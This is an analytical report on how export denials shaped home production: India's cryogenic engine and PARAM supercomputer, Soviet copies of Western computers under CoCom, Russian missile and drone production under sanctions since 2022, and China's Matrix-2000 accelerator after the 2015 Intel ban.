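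ISRO still imported some of what it needed, including special materials from Russia, a hydrogen plant from Germany and a foreign furnace for joining engine parts. Its own test site was late, so it had to pay for extra tests of the Russian-built stage in Russia.

Copying the Russian engine may also have been a mistake, because it used a complicated system that burns part of the fuel to drive the pumps and then feeds the gases into the main chamber. The engine ISRO shelved in 1991 had a simpler system, and ISRO returned to that type for its next, larger engine so that it could test the parts separately and finish sooner. Pakistan and Iran had similar trouble copying a difficult foreign centrifuge.

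### The refused Cray

India's dispute over supercomputers began when it asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American machine with two processors, for weather forecasting. The United States considered the machine too sophisticated to release, and in October 1987 India settled for a smaller version (Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). A minister told the upper house of parliament that the smaller machine met India's needs and used the same kind of processor (Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987)). The computer was under direct American security until 1994, and Indian engineers who wanted to use it for work on a combat aircraft and missiles were turned away.

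Cray built a second machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore around 1990. American officials wanted Cray staff stationed there to prevent nuclear weapons research, and the Indian government objected. After two years of argument, India dropped the purchase in December 1992. Halan (1993), in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, cites a *Washington Post* report that the $10 million computer was still in Cray's factory, where staff used it to test spare parts.

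By then India had an alternative. It had founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988 and given it 375 million rupees and three years to build a supercomputer. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, gives the delays over the first Cray as a major motive, along with confidence in Indian engineers. C-DAC's machine, PARAM, linked 256 small processors that worked on a problem together. C-DAC finished it in August 1991, on time and within budget.

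India developed most of the PARAM supercomputer itself but imported the processors, called transputers. Geospatial World points out that these were British, so the American embargo did not cover them. The American controls had stopped India from buying a complete machine but left it free to buy the parts for another kind. An eight-processor PARAM could process a satellite radar image in 40 minutes, compared with eight hours on India's older equipment.

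PARAM had a theoretical top speed of a billion calculations a second, against roughly 400 million for the two-processor Cray X-MP that India had originally wanted. On real programs it reached only 100 to 200 million, which was closer to the speed of the smaller Cray, and engineers had to rewrite their programs to run on many processors at once. The X-MP was also an old design by 1991, so India had roughly caught up with American technology of the early 1980s.

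PARAM was cheap, at about $350,000 for one version, and C-DAC sold machines to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. A Cray official complained that the American government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, replied that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. He was partly right, because India had to spend three years on a machine that was harder to use than a Cray. But the United States also lost any say over how India used its supercomputer, so India could run weapons calculations on PARAM, which the conditions attached to a Cray would have forbidden.

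### Falling behind after PARAM

C-DAC's machines could not keep up with foreign computers on their original processors. By early 1992 C-DAC considered those processors too weak and switched to a chip from the American company Intel. Its later machines used processors from Sun and IBM, also American. C-DAC had planned to reach a trillion calculations a second by 1998. That year's PARAM 10000 reached 100 billion, a tenth of the target, according to Down To Earth's *Giga-hit or mega-flop?*. Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer* reports that a later model with IBM processors reached a trillion.

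By 1996 the United States had relaxed its controls, and Cray was offering India much more advanced machines than the one India had been refused (Martin and Raghuram, *Fray over Cray*, 1996). The same year an American company shipped a supercomputer to the Bangalore institute that had been denied a Cray, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998). The original denial had therefore lasted about as long as India took to build a usable substitute and outgrow it. The United States tightened its rules again after India's 1998 nuclear tests.

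India started a new national supercomputing programme in 2015. Goswami says it has produced 37 machines with around half Indian content, which together perform about 40 petaflops, or 40 million billion calculations a second. Frontier, a single American machine, passed 1,000 petaflops in 2022. India learned to build supercomputers in three years, but it still buys the fastest-changing parts abroad, and its machines remain far behind the world's leading ones.

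The table counts the years from the refusal or cancellation to the first working Indian substitute.

| Denied item | Stopgap | Years to home production | Remaining gap in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian help with reactors | Completing the second Rajasthan reactor | 10 (1974–1984) | Early Indian reactors produced about 220 megawatts each, against 1,000 for Russian ones that India later imported |
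| Heavy water without inspections | Smuggled supplies | 3 to the first plant, 17 to the sixth | None; India had a surplus by 1998 |
| Natural uranium | An old stockpile, then running reactors at part power | Not enough after 34 (1974–2008) | Capacity factor of 50% in 2007–08, against 80% five years earlier |
| Cryogenic engine technology | Seven finished Russian stages | 21 (1993–2014) | Satellite of about 2 tonnes in 2014, against 2.5 planned |
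| Two-processor Cray X-MP | A smaller Cray | 4 (1987–1991), with imported processors | Faster on paper but often slower in use; far behind the leading machines later |

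## The Western embargo on computers for the Soviet Union

The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union for more than four decades, whereas the United States refused India one model of supercomputer for a few years. The allies coordinated the Soviet restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 and dissolved in March 1994. For most of the 1980s, its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members made decisions by consensus, and each enforced the common lists of controlled goods through its own export licences. The three lists covered weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use goods, which included computers and chipmaking tools.

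American export rules for computers depended on the machine's speed. In March 1974 President Nixon approved *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*, a directive that the CIA later released. It raised the limit for easy licences from 8 million to 32 million bits of data processed per second. Officials would consider faster machines case by case, and only for demonstrably peaceful uses. Gus Weiss, the White House official who ran the study behind the policy, recalls in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that his team expected few sales anyway, because the Soviet Union could not pay for many imports. They assumed it would spend its foreign currency on the most powerful machines, which could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes.

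American experts came to think that denying the Soviet Union manufacturing tools mattered more than denying it computers. In *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study of export controls, the US National Academies explained that a few key machines can help a country make large quantities of other equipment. The same reasoning lies behind today's limits on chipmaking tools for China. But the embargo had gaps. Until 1980 the Soviet Union could legally buy hundreds of tons of the purified silicon used to make chips, and in the 1970s a Japanese company sold it an entire factory for making computer memory.

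### Copies of IBM and DEC machines

The Soviet Union and its allies modelled their main family of large computers, called Ryad, on IBM's System/360 and later its System/370. According to the CIA's 1985 assessment *Soviet Computer Technology*, copying a proven machine saved them much of the cost of development and most of the cost of writing software. The Soviet Ryad models came into use seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated.

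For smaller computers, Soviet engineers copied the PDP-11 from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The copies appeared three to five years after the originals and could run DEC's programs unchanged. Soviet microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculations, also mostly followed American designs, four to seven years later. The Soviet version of Intel's 8080A kept Intel's part number.

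Soviet factories had more trouble with quantity. In 1979 officials hoped to be making 1,000 small computers a year in their main series by 1982. DEC had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed worldwide by the end of 1981. Companies outside the Communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

Low output also slowed learning. American chipmakers credited much of their skill to very large production runs, which let them quickly find the steps that were spoiling the chips. A Soviet factory making far fewer chips would take longer to find the same faults.

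### The Farewell documents

The Soviet Union also acquired Western equipment illegally. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment in about ten years, enough to cover every stage of production. Much of the equipment came through dealers such as Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time had more than 75 front companies. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven newer DEC computers useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

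Western governments learned the scale of this effort from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 he began passing on what would amount to some 4,000 secret documents. They included reports from the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development and kept lists of the Western technology that ministries wanted. The reports for 1976–1980 gave these results:

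- Soviet agencies fully met more than 3,500 requests for Western equipment or documents.
- About 70% of the items they acquired were under Western export controls.
- The ministries reckoned that they had saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs.
- The ministries for aviation and for armour and optics saved almost 500 million roubles of this, equal to over 100,000 person-years of research.

Papers on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved the Soviet Union an estimated five years of development, one of the largest gains from a single acquisition. More typically, Western documents and equipment saved up to two years on advanced projects and up to five on early ones.

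These figures come from officials who had reason to exaggerate their success. American accounts also disagree about how many requests the Soviet agencies met. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says they met about a third each year, at least in part. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of the 1987 study, reports that half were fully met over five years. Weiss says the KGB's technology unit met two-thirds to three-quarters. The accounts cover different periods and agencies, which may explain some of the disagreement.

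The Commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for buying Western documents and sample equipment. Over five years that would come to 2.5 billion roubles, well above the reported savings of 1.4 billion. This supports the National Academies' conclusion that the controls slowed Soviet acquisitions and raised their price. It does not prove that the purchases were not worth the money, because the savings leave out capital costs and the value of getting better weapons sooner.

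Vetrov's documents also helped Western governments disrupt the effort by expelling or exposing about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss writes that the CIA used the Soviet lists to supply faulty goods, including altered chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment.

### The size of the lag

The table gives the CIA's estimates from late 1984.

| Technology | Estimated American lead |
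|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Small computers (16-bit) | 4–6 years |
| Large computers | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years |

Most of these figures compare the dates when similar products first reached users. The CIA thought poor quality and low output put the Soviet Union several years further behind, about four years in the case of large computers. It expected the lag to grow by one to three years by 1986.

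Other estimates were similar. In 1987 the National Academies put the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that it was catching up. Their 1991 report, *Finding Common Ground*, gave a lag of at least 5 to 10 years. By then the United States led in 15 of 20 military technologies, compared with 13 of 20 in 1986, though the two lists were not identical. Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, later put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years.

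Soviet industry had done far better with the atomic bomb, a fixed goal, than with computers, which foreign firms kept improving. By 1980 Soviet users had enough 16-kilobit memory chips of acceptable quality, and within a few years Soviet factories were probably making samples of a 64-kilobit chip. By late 1984 American and Japanese factories were producing 256-kilobit chips and had built one-megabit prototypes. When the first Ryad computers, which were copies of an IBM family, reached users, IBM was already delivering its next family. The Soviet Union then copied that family with about the same delay.

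### Embargo, planning or copying

The CIA's 1985 list of reasons for the Soviet lag in computers did not include the embargo. The CIA said central planning was too rigid to supply new components when computer factories needed them. Managers cared more about meeting quotas than about quality, and had little reason to risk trying anything new. Design institutes worked apart from the factories, which sometimes had to redesign the institutes' products before making them. Secrecy led teams to repeat each other's work, and some officials feared that computers would weaken the state's control over information. The CIA's 1986 report on Soviet chips likewise put such failings ahead of export controls.

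The Japanese-built memory factory in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, made plated-wire memory, an older type that stores data in magnetically coated wires. The Japanese company supplied the equipment and detailed instructions, and handed over the plant in December 1976. The plant could in theory make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. Soviet industry had legally bought what an embargo is supposed to withhold, and still could not use it well. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the year it handed over the plant, so the plant would soon have been out of date even if it had run perfectly.

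Bulgaria was under the same CoCom embargo, but it began making a 200-megabyte disk drive in small numbers about four years before the Soviet Union announced its own. The Soviet drive came about ten years after IBM's. The embargo is therefore unlikely to explain the last four years of that delay, though Soviet planners may have chosen to leave disk drives to Bulgaria.

The Soviet lag in software also suggests that access to Western technology was not the main problem. The CIA estimated that a team needed one to four years to copy a microprocessor, while even a novice could copy a program at once. Yet the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind in large software systems. If Western controls had been the main obstacle, software should have been its strongest area. The lag was partly due to slow computers, but also to low pay for programmers, poor tools and a lack of contact between programmers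 and users.

Copying contributed to the lag because Soviet engineers could not start until the original was on sale, and then had to work out how it was made and adapt it to Soviet factories. For a microprocessor, this process could account for most of a four-year lag. The National Academies thought reliance on outdated Western equipment might have widened the gap.

However, the Soviet Union did not do clearly better with its own designs than by copying. In the 1970s a Moscow institute designed the Elbrus-1, a fast computer meant to have up to ten processors. A CIA source knew of only one machine with even two, and the CIA did not count the Elbrus-1 as a supercomputer. The Soviet computer industry had also fallen behind before it began copying IBM, so copying was at least partly a response to that lag.

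The strongest evidence that the embargo mattered comes from chipmaking. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Soviet lag in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and attributed most of the improvement to illegally acquired Western equipment. If it was right, a tighter embargo would have left Soviet chipmakers much further behind. The Pentagon had reason to stress this because it wanted stricter controls. But the CIA also thought that the Soviet Union could temporarily close particular gaps if it obtained complete factories or detailed production methods from abroad.

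The embargo probably added years to the Soviet lag in chipmaking, which depended on precise foreign machines, and less to the lag in most other areas. Its effect also depended on how well the industry was run, because a better-run industry could have replaced more of the missing imports. Without an embargo, the Soviet Union could have bought more finished computers, but its shortage of foreign currency would have limited how many. It could legally buy some personal computers from Taiwan and South Korea even before CoCom lifted its controls on most personal computers in 1990.

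### Whether the lag limited Soviet weapons

The Soviet armed forces had first claim on the best computers. The CIA believed that important projects could get computers if they needed only a few, and that civilian users and the Soviet Union's allies bore the shortage. The National Academies found that many of the Soviet weapons in service were as modern as Western ones. Western armies bought equipment so slowly that their weapons often contained older electronics than civilian products did. The Soviet Union could therefore match some Western weapons with chips several years out of date. Since the mid-1970s its missiles and other weapons had used copies of a family of simple chips from the American company Texas Instruments. Even the American Minuteman nuclear missile used plated-wire memory, the type the Yerevan factory was supposed to make.

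Soviet engineers could also design around unreliable parts. They put three computers in each intercontinental missile so that it could still fly if one failed. The American Minuteman and MX missiles used a single computer for the same work. Individual Soviet computers did fail in test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that failed because the whole onboard computer system had failed.

The lag may still have harmed the Soviet military despite these successes. Soviet designers traditionally preferred simple weapons, but they may also have kept their plans modest because they knew their computers were weak. The CIA thought both explanations were partly true. It was more confident about systems that needed very fast computers, such as missile defence and large command networks that had to process data as it arrived. It believed the lack of such computers had delayed or weakened some of these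 systems and prevented others altogether, but acknowledged that this was partly speculation.

A few machine tools had a clearer military effect. In late 1983 and early 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, illegally sold the Soviet Union several milling machines that could cut complex shapes very precisely, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied the electronic controls and software. Soviet factories used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers for submarines and warships. The National Academies judged that these propellers substantially reduced the United States' ability to find and follow Soviet vessels, and called the sale perhaps the most damaging of its kind in the 1980s. The gain lasted because the propellers stayed quiet however fast Western industry advanced. Soviet chipmakers, by contrast, had acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment and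 were still at least four years behind.

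## Russian missiles and drones since 2022

The Soviet Union could often wait years for a copied chip, but a country at war uses up missiles and drones every day. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and their allies stopped selling it much of the technology its weapons factories had been buying. Their earlier controls, which followed the annexation of Crimea in 2014, had mostly aimed to limit the long-term development of Russian oil and gas. The new controls were meant to affect the war itself, and sooner, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a study from the Kyiv School of Economics (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026).

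### The controls and the priority list

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues matched the sanctions lists of 35 countries with Russian customs records and found that the bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value (*Trade Sanctions*, 2025). Some American controls also apply to goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, extended this rule to 39 more customs codes in April 2024 (JD Supra, *Current State of U.S. Export Controls*, 2024).

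Customs officers cannot check every shipment equally closely, so the allies drew up a shorter list of the goods Russia most needs for its weapons. BIS published 38 items in July 2023, and its *Common High Priority List* now has 50. The table combines the list's tiers with findings from two editions of the KSE Institute's tracker, the second of which is Risinger and Hilgenstock's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026).

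| Tier | Goods | Russian imports after February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits (chips) | Hong Kong became the largest supplier but hardly replaced the lost Dutch sales |
| 2 | Wireless, satellite navigation and simple electronic parts | Non-Chinese suppliers charged less than the world price |
| 3.A | Other electronic parts, navigation equipment, cameras | Non-Chinese suppliers charged little more than the world price |
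| 3.B | Bearings, optics and other mechanical parts | Probably little decline; Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand sold more |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Russia paid well above the world price |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Imports rose, at about four times the price China's other customers paid |

### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

In August 2022 the British defence institute RUSI published *Silicon Lifeline*, an examination of 27 modern Russian military systems, including cruise missiles and communications equipment. The investigators found at least 450 different foreign-made electronic components, 317 of which appeared to come from American companies (Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022)). Gary Somerville, a co-author, said that Russia did not seem able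 to make many of these parts itself at the same quality and scale (RUSI's *‘Silicon Lifeline’* (2022)). Jack Watling, another co-author, told the BBC that Russia would not be able to replace the weapons it had used up if the allies could deny it the components (RUSI's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* (2022)).

These weapons showed how much Russian designers relied on Western electronics, but Russia could have bought the parts long before the controls. Newer weapons are better evidence that the supply continued. In May 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR) published a breakdown of the Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone that Russia had just started using. The drone also had foreign electronics and engines, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine's Intelligence Reveals Russia's New Jet-Powered Geran-4 Drone* (2026).

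### How far imports fell

Russia's imports of priority goods fell to well under half their pre-war level within months of the invasion. They began to recover in late 2022, mostly through China, so the worst shortage lasted less than a year. Researchers disagree about how fully imports recovered.

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KSE Institute's *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production* | Records of individual Russian transactions, 2023 | Battlefield goods down 10% from before the sanctions; other components down almost 29% |
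| *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (2024), published by the think tank Bruegel | Imports of battlefield goods since mid-2022 | Close to the pre-invasion level |
| Egorov and colleagues | Russian customs records to December 2023 | Sanctioned products down 27% compared with other products |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Other countries' reported exports to Russia, to 2025 | Priority goods down by more than half for an extended period |

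Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and the unofficial customs records are incomplete after 2023. The newer KSE studies therefore rely on what other countries report selling to Russia. Risinger and colleagues warn that this misses some trade, especially from China and Hong Kong, so the true fall is probably smaller than they estimate. The studies also cover different lists of goods.

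All these totals except the 27% are explicitly or probably in money terms, so the quantity of goods may have fallen by more than the totals did. If Russia spent 10% less but prices had risen by half, it would have received 40% fewer goods.

Egorov and colleagues made the most careful comparison, measuring how imports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods changed after the invasion while allowing for changes in demand for each type of product. Direct imports from the sanctioning countries fell by 55% on average, and by 72% at the end of 2023. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey rose by nearly 150%. Almost all of this increase was in goods made outside the country that shipped them, and about two-thirds of it came originally from countries that had banned the sale. In the first two years, then, Russia's new suppliers mainly resold Western products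 and replaced far less with goods from their own factories.

China largely replaced Western suppliers for some goods. Before the war, Western countries supplied about half of Russia's static converters, which change electric current from one form to another. By 2025 China supplied 95% of them. But China could not replace Western processors in this way, and Russia bought more of those from Hong Kong, which probably resold Western products.

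### Enforcement in third countries

Some of the best-known routes around the sanctions carried little trade. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that EU exports of sanctioned goods to three countries in Central Asia and the Caucasus rose by 30% relative to other goods. The increase made up for only a small fraction of the lost direct sales to Russia, though it mattered more for certain products.

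India was briefly a much more important supplier. In 2023 it sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A goods in an average month. Sales reached $137 million in August 2024, but were back to $7 million by September. The United States had threatened sanctions in December 2023 against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and in July 2024 a senior Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks.

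Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* that the EU bans raised trade costs by only 19%, far less than a fully enforced ban would have. Stronger enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 then cut exports to 8% of their pre-war level. These results suggest that two years of weak enforcement gave Russia time to adapt, and that governments could have imposed a much tighter embargo sooner. China is harder to pressure, and its share of Russia's priority imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

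### What the substitutes cost

By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for priority goods, a premium of around 300%. But across all suppliers, the premium over world prices stayed below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock caution that the results depend heavily on how they combine very different goods. A single customs code can cover cheap and expensive versions of a part. Russia also already paid China a premium in 2021.

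Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, reports a smaller effect in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (2026). Chinese prices rose by 40% to 60% more for sanctioned goods than for other goods, while prices from Central Asian countries as much as doubled. Her estimate is probably a better guide to the cost of the controls, because it measures the change in price and leaves out any premium Russia was already paying. Simola adds that Russian companies often rate the substitutes as lower in quality. *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026) likewise finds that other countries replaced much of the lost volume at significantly higher prices, particularly for strategic goods.

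A rough calculation shows how much such prices could reduce output. A Russian-made Geran-2, the propeller-driven version of the drone, costs about $35,000. This calculation assumes that imported parts make up a fifth of that, or $7,000. If Russia pays 50% above the normal price for them, buying at the normal price would let it build about 7% more drones with the same money. If it pays four times the normal price, it could build about 18% more. Higher prices alone therefore cannot have reduced drone production much, unless imported parts make up a far larger share of the cost.

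### How long the stocks lasted

Russia seems to have stocked up on chips shortly before the invasion. Its tier 1 imports from the Netherlands, then its main supplier, rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. The extra $43 million equalled about two months of normal Dutch supply. Weapons makers may also have had older stocks, but companies across the economy did not have enough to avoid losses. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian firms that had relied on soon-to-be-sanctioned imports lost revenue in 2022, and about as much again in 2023 compared with other firms.

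Finished missiles lasted somewhat longer. At the end of 2022, ten months into the war, HUR's chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said Russia had almost run out of ballistic missiles for its Iskander launchers. This was a wartime claim by an enemy of Russia, but if it was right, the pre-war stock and the missiles Russia had built since the invasion together lasted less than a year.

### Missile and drone production

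The table gives HUR's estimates of monthly output. The figures for 2024 and mid-2025 come from Kyiv Independent's *Russia's ballistic missile production up at least 66% over past year*, except for the RM-48U, whose 2025 figure is a monthly average from Fakti.bg's *Ukrainian Intelligence* (2026). The October 2026 figures come from Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR* (2026) and UNN's *DIU* (2026).

| Weapon | 2024 | 2025 | October 2026 | Stock in October 2026 |
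|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander-M, ballistic missile | About 40 (May) | 60–70 | About 65 | About 115 |
| Kinzhal, air-launched ballistic missile | 4–5 (April) | 10–15 | Suspended | – |
| RM-48U, air-defence missile adapted to hit ground targets | – | About 17 | About 40 | Up to 400 |
| Kh-101, air-launched cruise missile | – | 60–70 | Over 80 planned | – |
| Kalibr, ship-launched cruise missile | – | 25–30 | About 29 | Over 450 |
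| Oniks and Zircon, anti-ship missiles | – | 20–30 | About 12 | Over 720 |
| Geran attack drones | – | – | About 6,000 | About 6,200 |

(The last Oniks and Zircon rate is an average for January to July 2026. A dash means no figure.)

HUR gives journalists these figures without showing how it reached them, and Ukraine has reasons to stress the threat when asking allies for air defence. Western researchers mostly count launches, which can differ from the number of drones Russia makes. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, for example, uses data from the Ukrainian air force. Decoys that resemble the real drones also make the count harder, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025).

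The overall increase is nevertheless large. Iskander-M output rose by about 60% between May 2024 and October 2026, and production of the RM-48U more than doubled in a year. HUR puts total output at more than 200 missiles a month, up to 110 of them ballistic.

The growth was uneven, however. Output of Oniks and Zircon missiles appears to have fallen by at least 40% from the mid-2025 estimate, and Kalibr output barely changed. Drone production has also grown slowly, from about 5,500 a month in March 2026 to about 5,800 in August, when jet-powered models outnumbered propeller-driven ones for the first time (UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026)). Since then Russia has made fewer propeller-driven Geran-2s and more jet-powered drones, which may be a better use of the same factories because jet-powered drones are harder to shoot down.

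Russia is still using some weapons faster than it makes them. HUR put the stock of Iskander-Ms at almost 600 in mid-2025 and about 115 in October 2026. If both estimates are right, Russia fired about 30 more a month than it produced. The remaining Iskander-Ms equal less than two months' output, and the drone reserve equals about one month's. Russia's attacks this winter will therefore depend mostly on new production.

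### From Iranian drones to Russian ones

Russia's quickest success with domestic production was a weapon it had first imported. Iran delivered the first Shahed-136 drones in August 2022. About three months later, Russian officials agreed to pay $1.75 billion to make them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Russia's Tatarstan region. The factory there assembled its first drones from Iranian parts. In 2023 a second factory, in Izhevsk, started making a version whose navigation equipment, flight controller and warhead were Russian (Bondar 2026, CSIS). The Izhevsk factory replaced the Iranian engine, a copy of a German one, with Chinese copies of the same design.

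This took only about a year, partly because Iran shared the whole design. In the Soviet and Indian cases, engineers often had to work from a finished product or incomplete drawings. Making the drones at home also saved money. Russia reportedly paid Iran $200,000 for each drone, while building one at home cost an estimated $35,000, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025). The figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a selling price and the second a production cost. Home production ended Russia's dependence on Iran, but it still needs Chinese engines and foreign electronics, and *Russian Drone Warfare* lists electronic components among Russia's main remaining problems.

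Carbon fibre for drone bodies may be another bottleneck. Leaked documents from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, describe a plant in Tatarstan that would make it. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78% by 2029. Those figures imply that Russia was making about 36,000 a year when the plan was made, far below the current rate, so the plan may already be out of date. Rosatom also has reason to exaggerate the benefits of its own plant. Still, a planned increase of that size suggests that Russia had less carbon fibre than its drone makers could use.

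### Where home production fell short

BIS put chips in the top tier partly because Russia does not make them, and after four years of war it still doesn't. Russia bought more machine tools after 2022 than before, so the controls did not reduce the total supply. But it bought them from China at about four times the price other customers paid, though Western countries make the best ones. Russia would hardly have paid that much if it could have made enough good machine tools at home. The tools it bought will also be useful for years, whereas a chip in a missile is used once.

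Simola found no simple pattern in which imports Russian industry replaced. Russian industry failed to increase production of cables, which are easy to make, but replaced some fairly complex radio equipment (bne IntelliNews' *Russian struggling with import substitution study finds*). Most of the production figures are in roubles, so part of the apparent growth is inflation.

Some of the missiles also show signs of poor quality. HUR says Russia suspended production of the Kinzhal because it was inaccurate, and returned batches of Kh-101s to the factories because they did not release properly from aircraft. Worse components could cause such faults, but so could rushed work or bad design, and HUR does not attribute them to export controls.

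### Higher output under tighter controls

Whatever the controls did to the rest of the economy, they did not stop Russia's missile factories from expanding. People who think the controls failed can cite this growth. Watling had warned that Russia could not rebuild its arsenal without Western parts, but HUR estimates that Russia's stock of Iskander missiles grew from almost none at the end of 2022 to almost 600 in mid-2025. Ballistic missile output rose by at least two-thirds between spring 2024 and mid-2025, soon after the allies had greatly tightened enforcement.

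But the government was also spending far more on the war. Simola reports that Russian state support for the economy was about 12–13% of GDP over 2022–2025, and much of it went to war-related industries. That much money would have raised output even if the controls were doing considerable harm.

The best evidence of harm comes from company accounts. Egorov and colleagues found that firms that had imported soon-to-be-sanctioned goods lost 14% of their revenue compared with similar firms, and that the loss was about 20% in science and technology. Firms that had sold to the military were also harmed, and the value of government contracts won by exposed firms fell by 31%. Competitors did not make up the lost production. The data cover thousands of firms and end in 2023, so they do not show what happened at the few factories that assemble missiles. As in the Soviet Union, the government may have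 given those factories the parts they needed and left other users short.

The controls therefore probably reduced Russia's missile output most in 2022 and early 2023, before the new supply routes were working well. If they delayed the rise in Iskander-M output from 40 to 65 a month by even six months, Russia would have had 150 fewer missiles to fire, more than its whole stock in October 2026. No available figure shows whether the delay was that long. By 2024 the likelier effects were higher prices, less reliable parts and dependence on China, but Russia still made more missiles each month than it had the year before.

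## China's supercomputers and Huawei's phones, 2015–2023

Unlike Russia, China already had chip designers and factories when the United States began denying it particular chips, so it could try to make its own replacements. In 2015 the United States blocked sales of Intel chips to the builders of the world's fastest supercomputer. From 2019 it cut off Huawei, then one of the world's largest phone makers, first from American parts and then from the foreign factories that made its phone chips.

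### Intel's chips for Tianhe-2

In June 2013, the supercomputer Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had built it with 32,000 Intel main processors and 48,000 Intel accelerators, chips that do most of the arithmetic. *China's HPC development in the next 5 years* (Qian, 2016) reports that the Chinese programme approved an upgrade in July 2014. NUDT would replace the accelerators with Intel's next model, Knights Landing, raising the machine's theoretical speed from 55 petaflops to about 100.

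Intel stopped providing technical support around the end of September. Yutong Lu, Tianhe's deputy chief designer, told the trade magazine Scientific Computing World that this was how the Chinese side learned of the American decision. Intel later explained in CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* that it had applied for an export licence and the US government had turned it down.

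The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the decision on 18 February 2015 in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS added NUDT and three supercomputing centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, because it believed that their Tianhe machines were used in work on nuclear explosives. Lu denied this. BIS gave no advance public notice, partly because a warning would have encouraged the four organisations to stock up.

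Intel had already delivered enough main processors to NUDT for the whole upgrade, which required only about 3,600 more than the original machine. NUDT still needed the accelerator.

### A Chinese accelerator, one or two years late

In July 2015, about nine months after Intel stopped its support, Lu presented a Chinese replacement called the Matrix-2000. The Next Platform, a trade site, inferred that NUDT had already been developing the chip, since it had worked on similar ones for years. The refusal therefore probably made an existing project urgent rather than starting a new one.

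NUDT hoped to install the Matrix-2000 by 2016. In September 2017 the work was only a quarter done, though NUDT expected to finish that November, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator* (2017). The table compares the original machine, the two versions of the upgrade and Sunway TaihuLight, a separate Chinese supercomputer. The measured speed is the result on Linpack, the test used to rank supercomputers.

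| Machine | Main source of computing power | Date | Theoretical speed (petaflops) | Measured speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | Intel Knights Corner | May 2013 | 54.9 | 33.9 |
| Upgrade as planned | Intel Knights Landing | November 2015 or 2016 | About 100 | – |
| Tianhe-2A | Chinese Matrix-2000 | Expected November 2017 | 95 | 61.4 (June 2018) |
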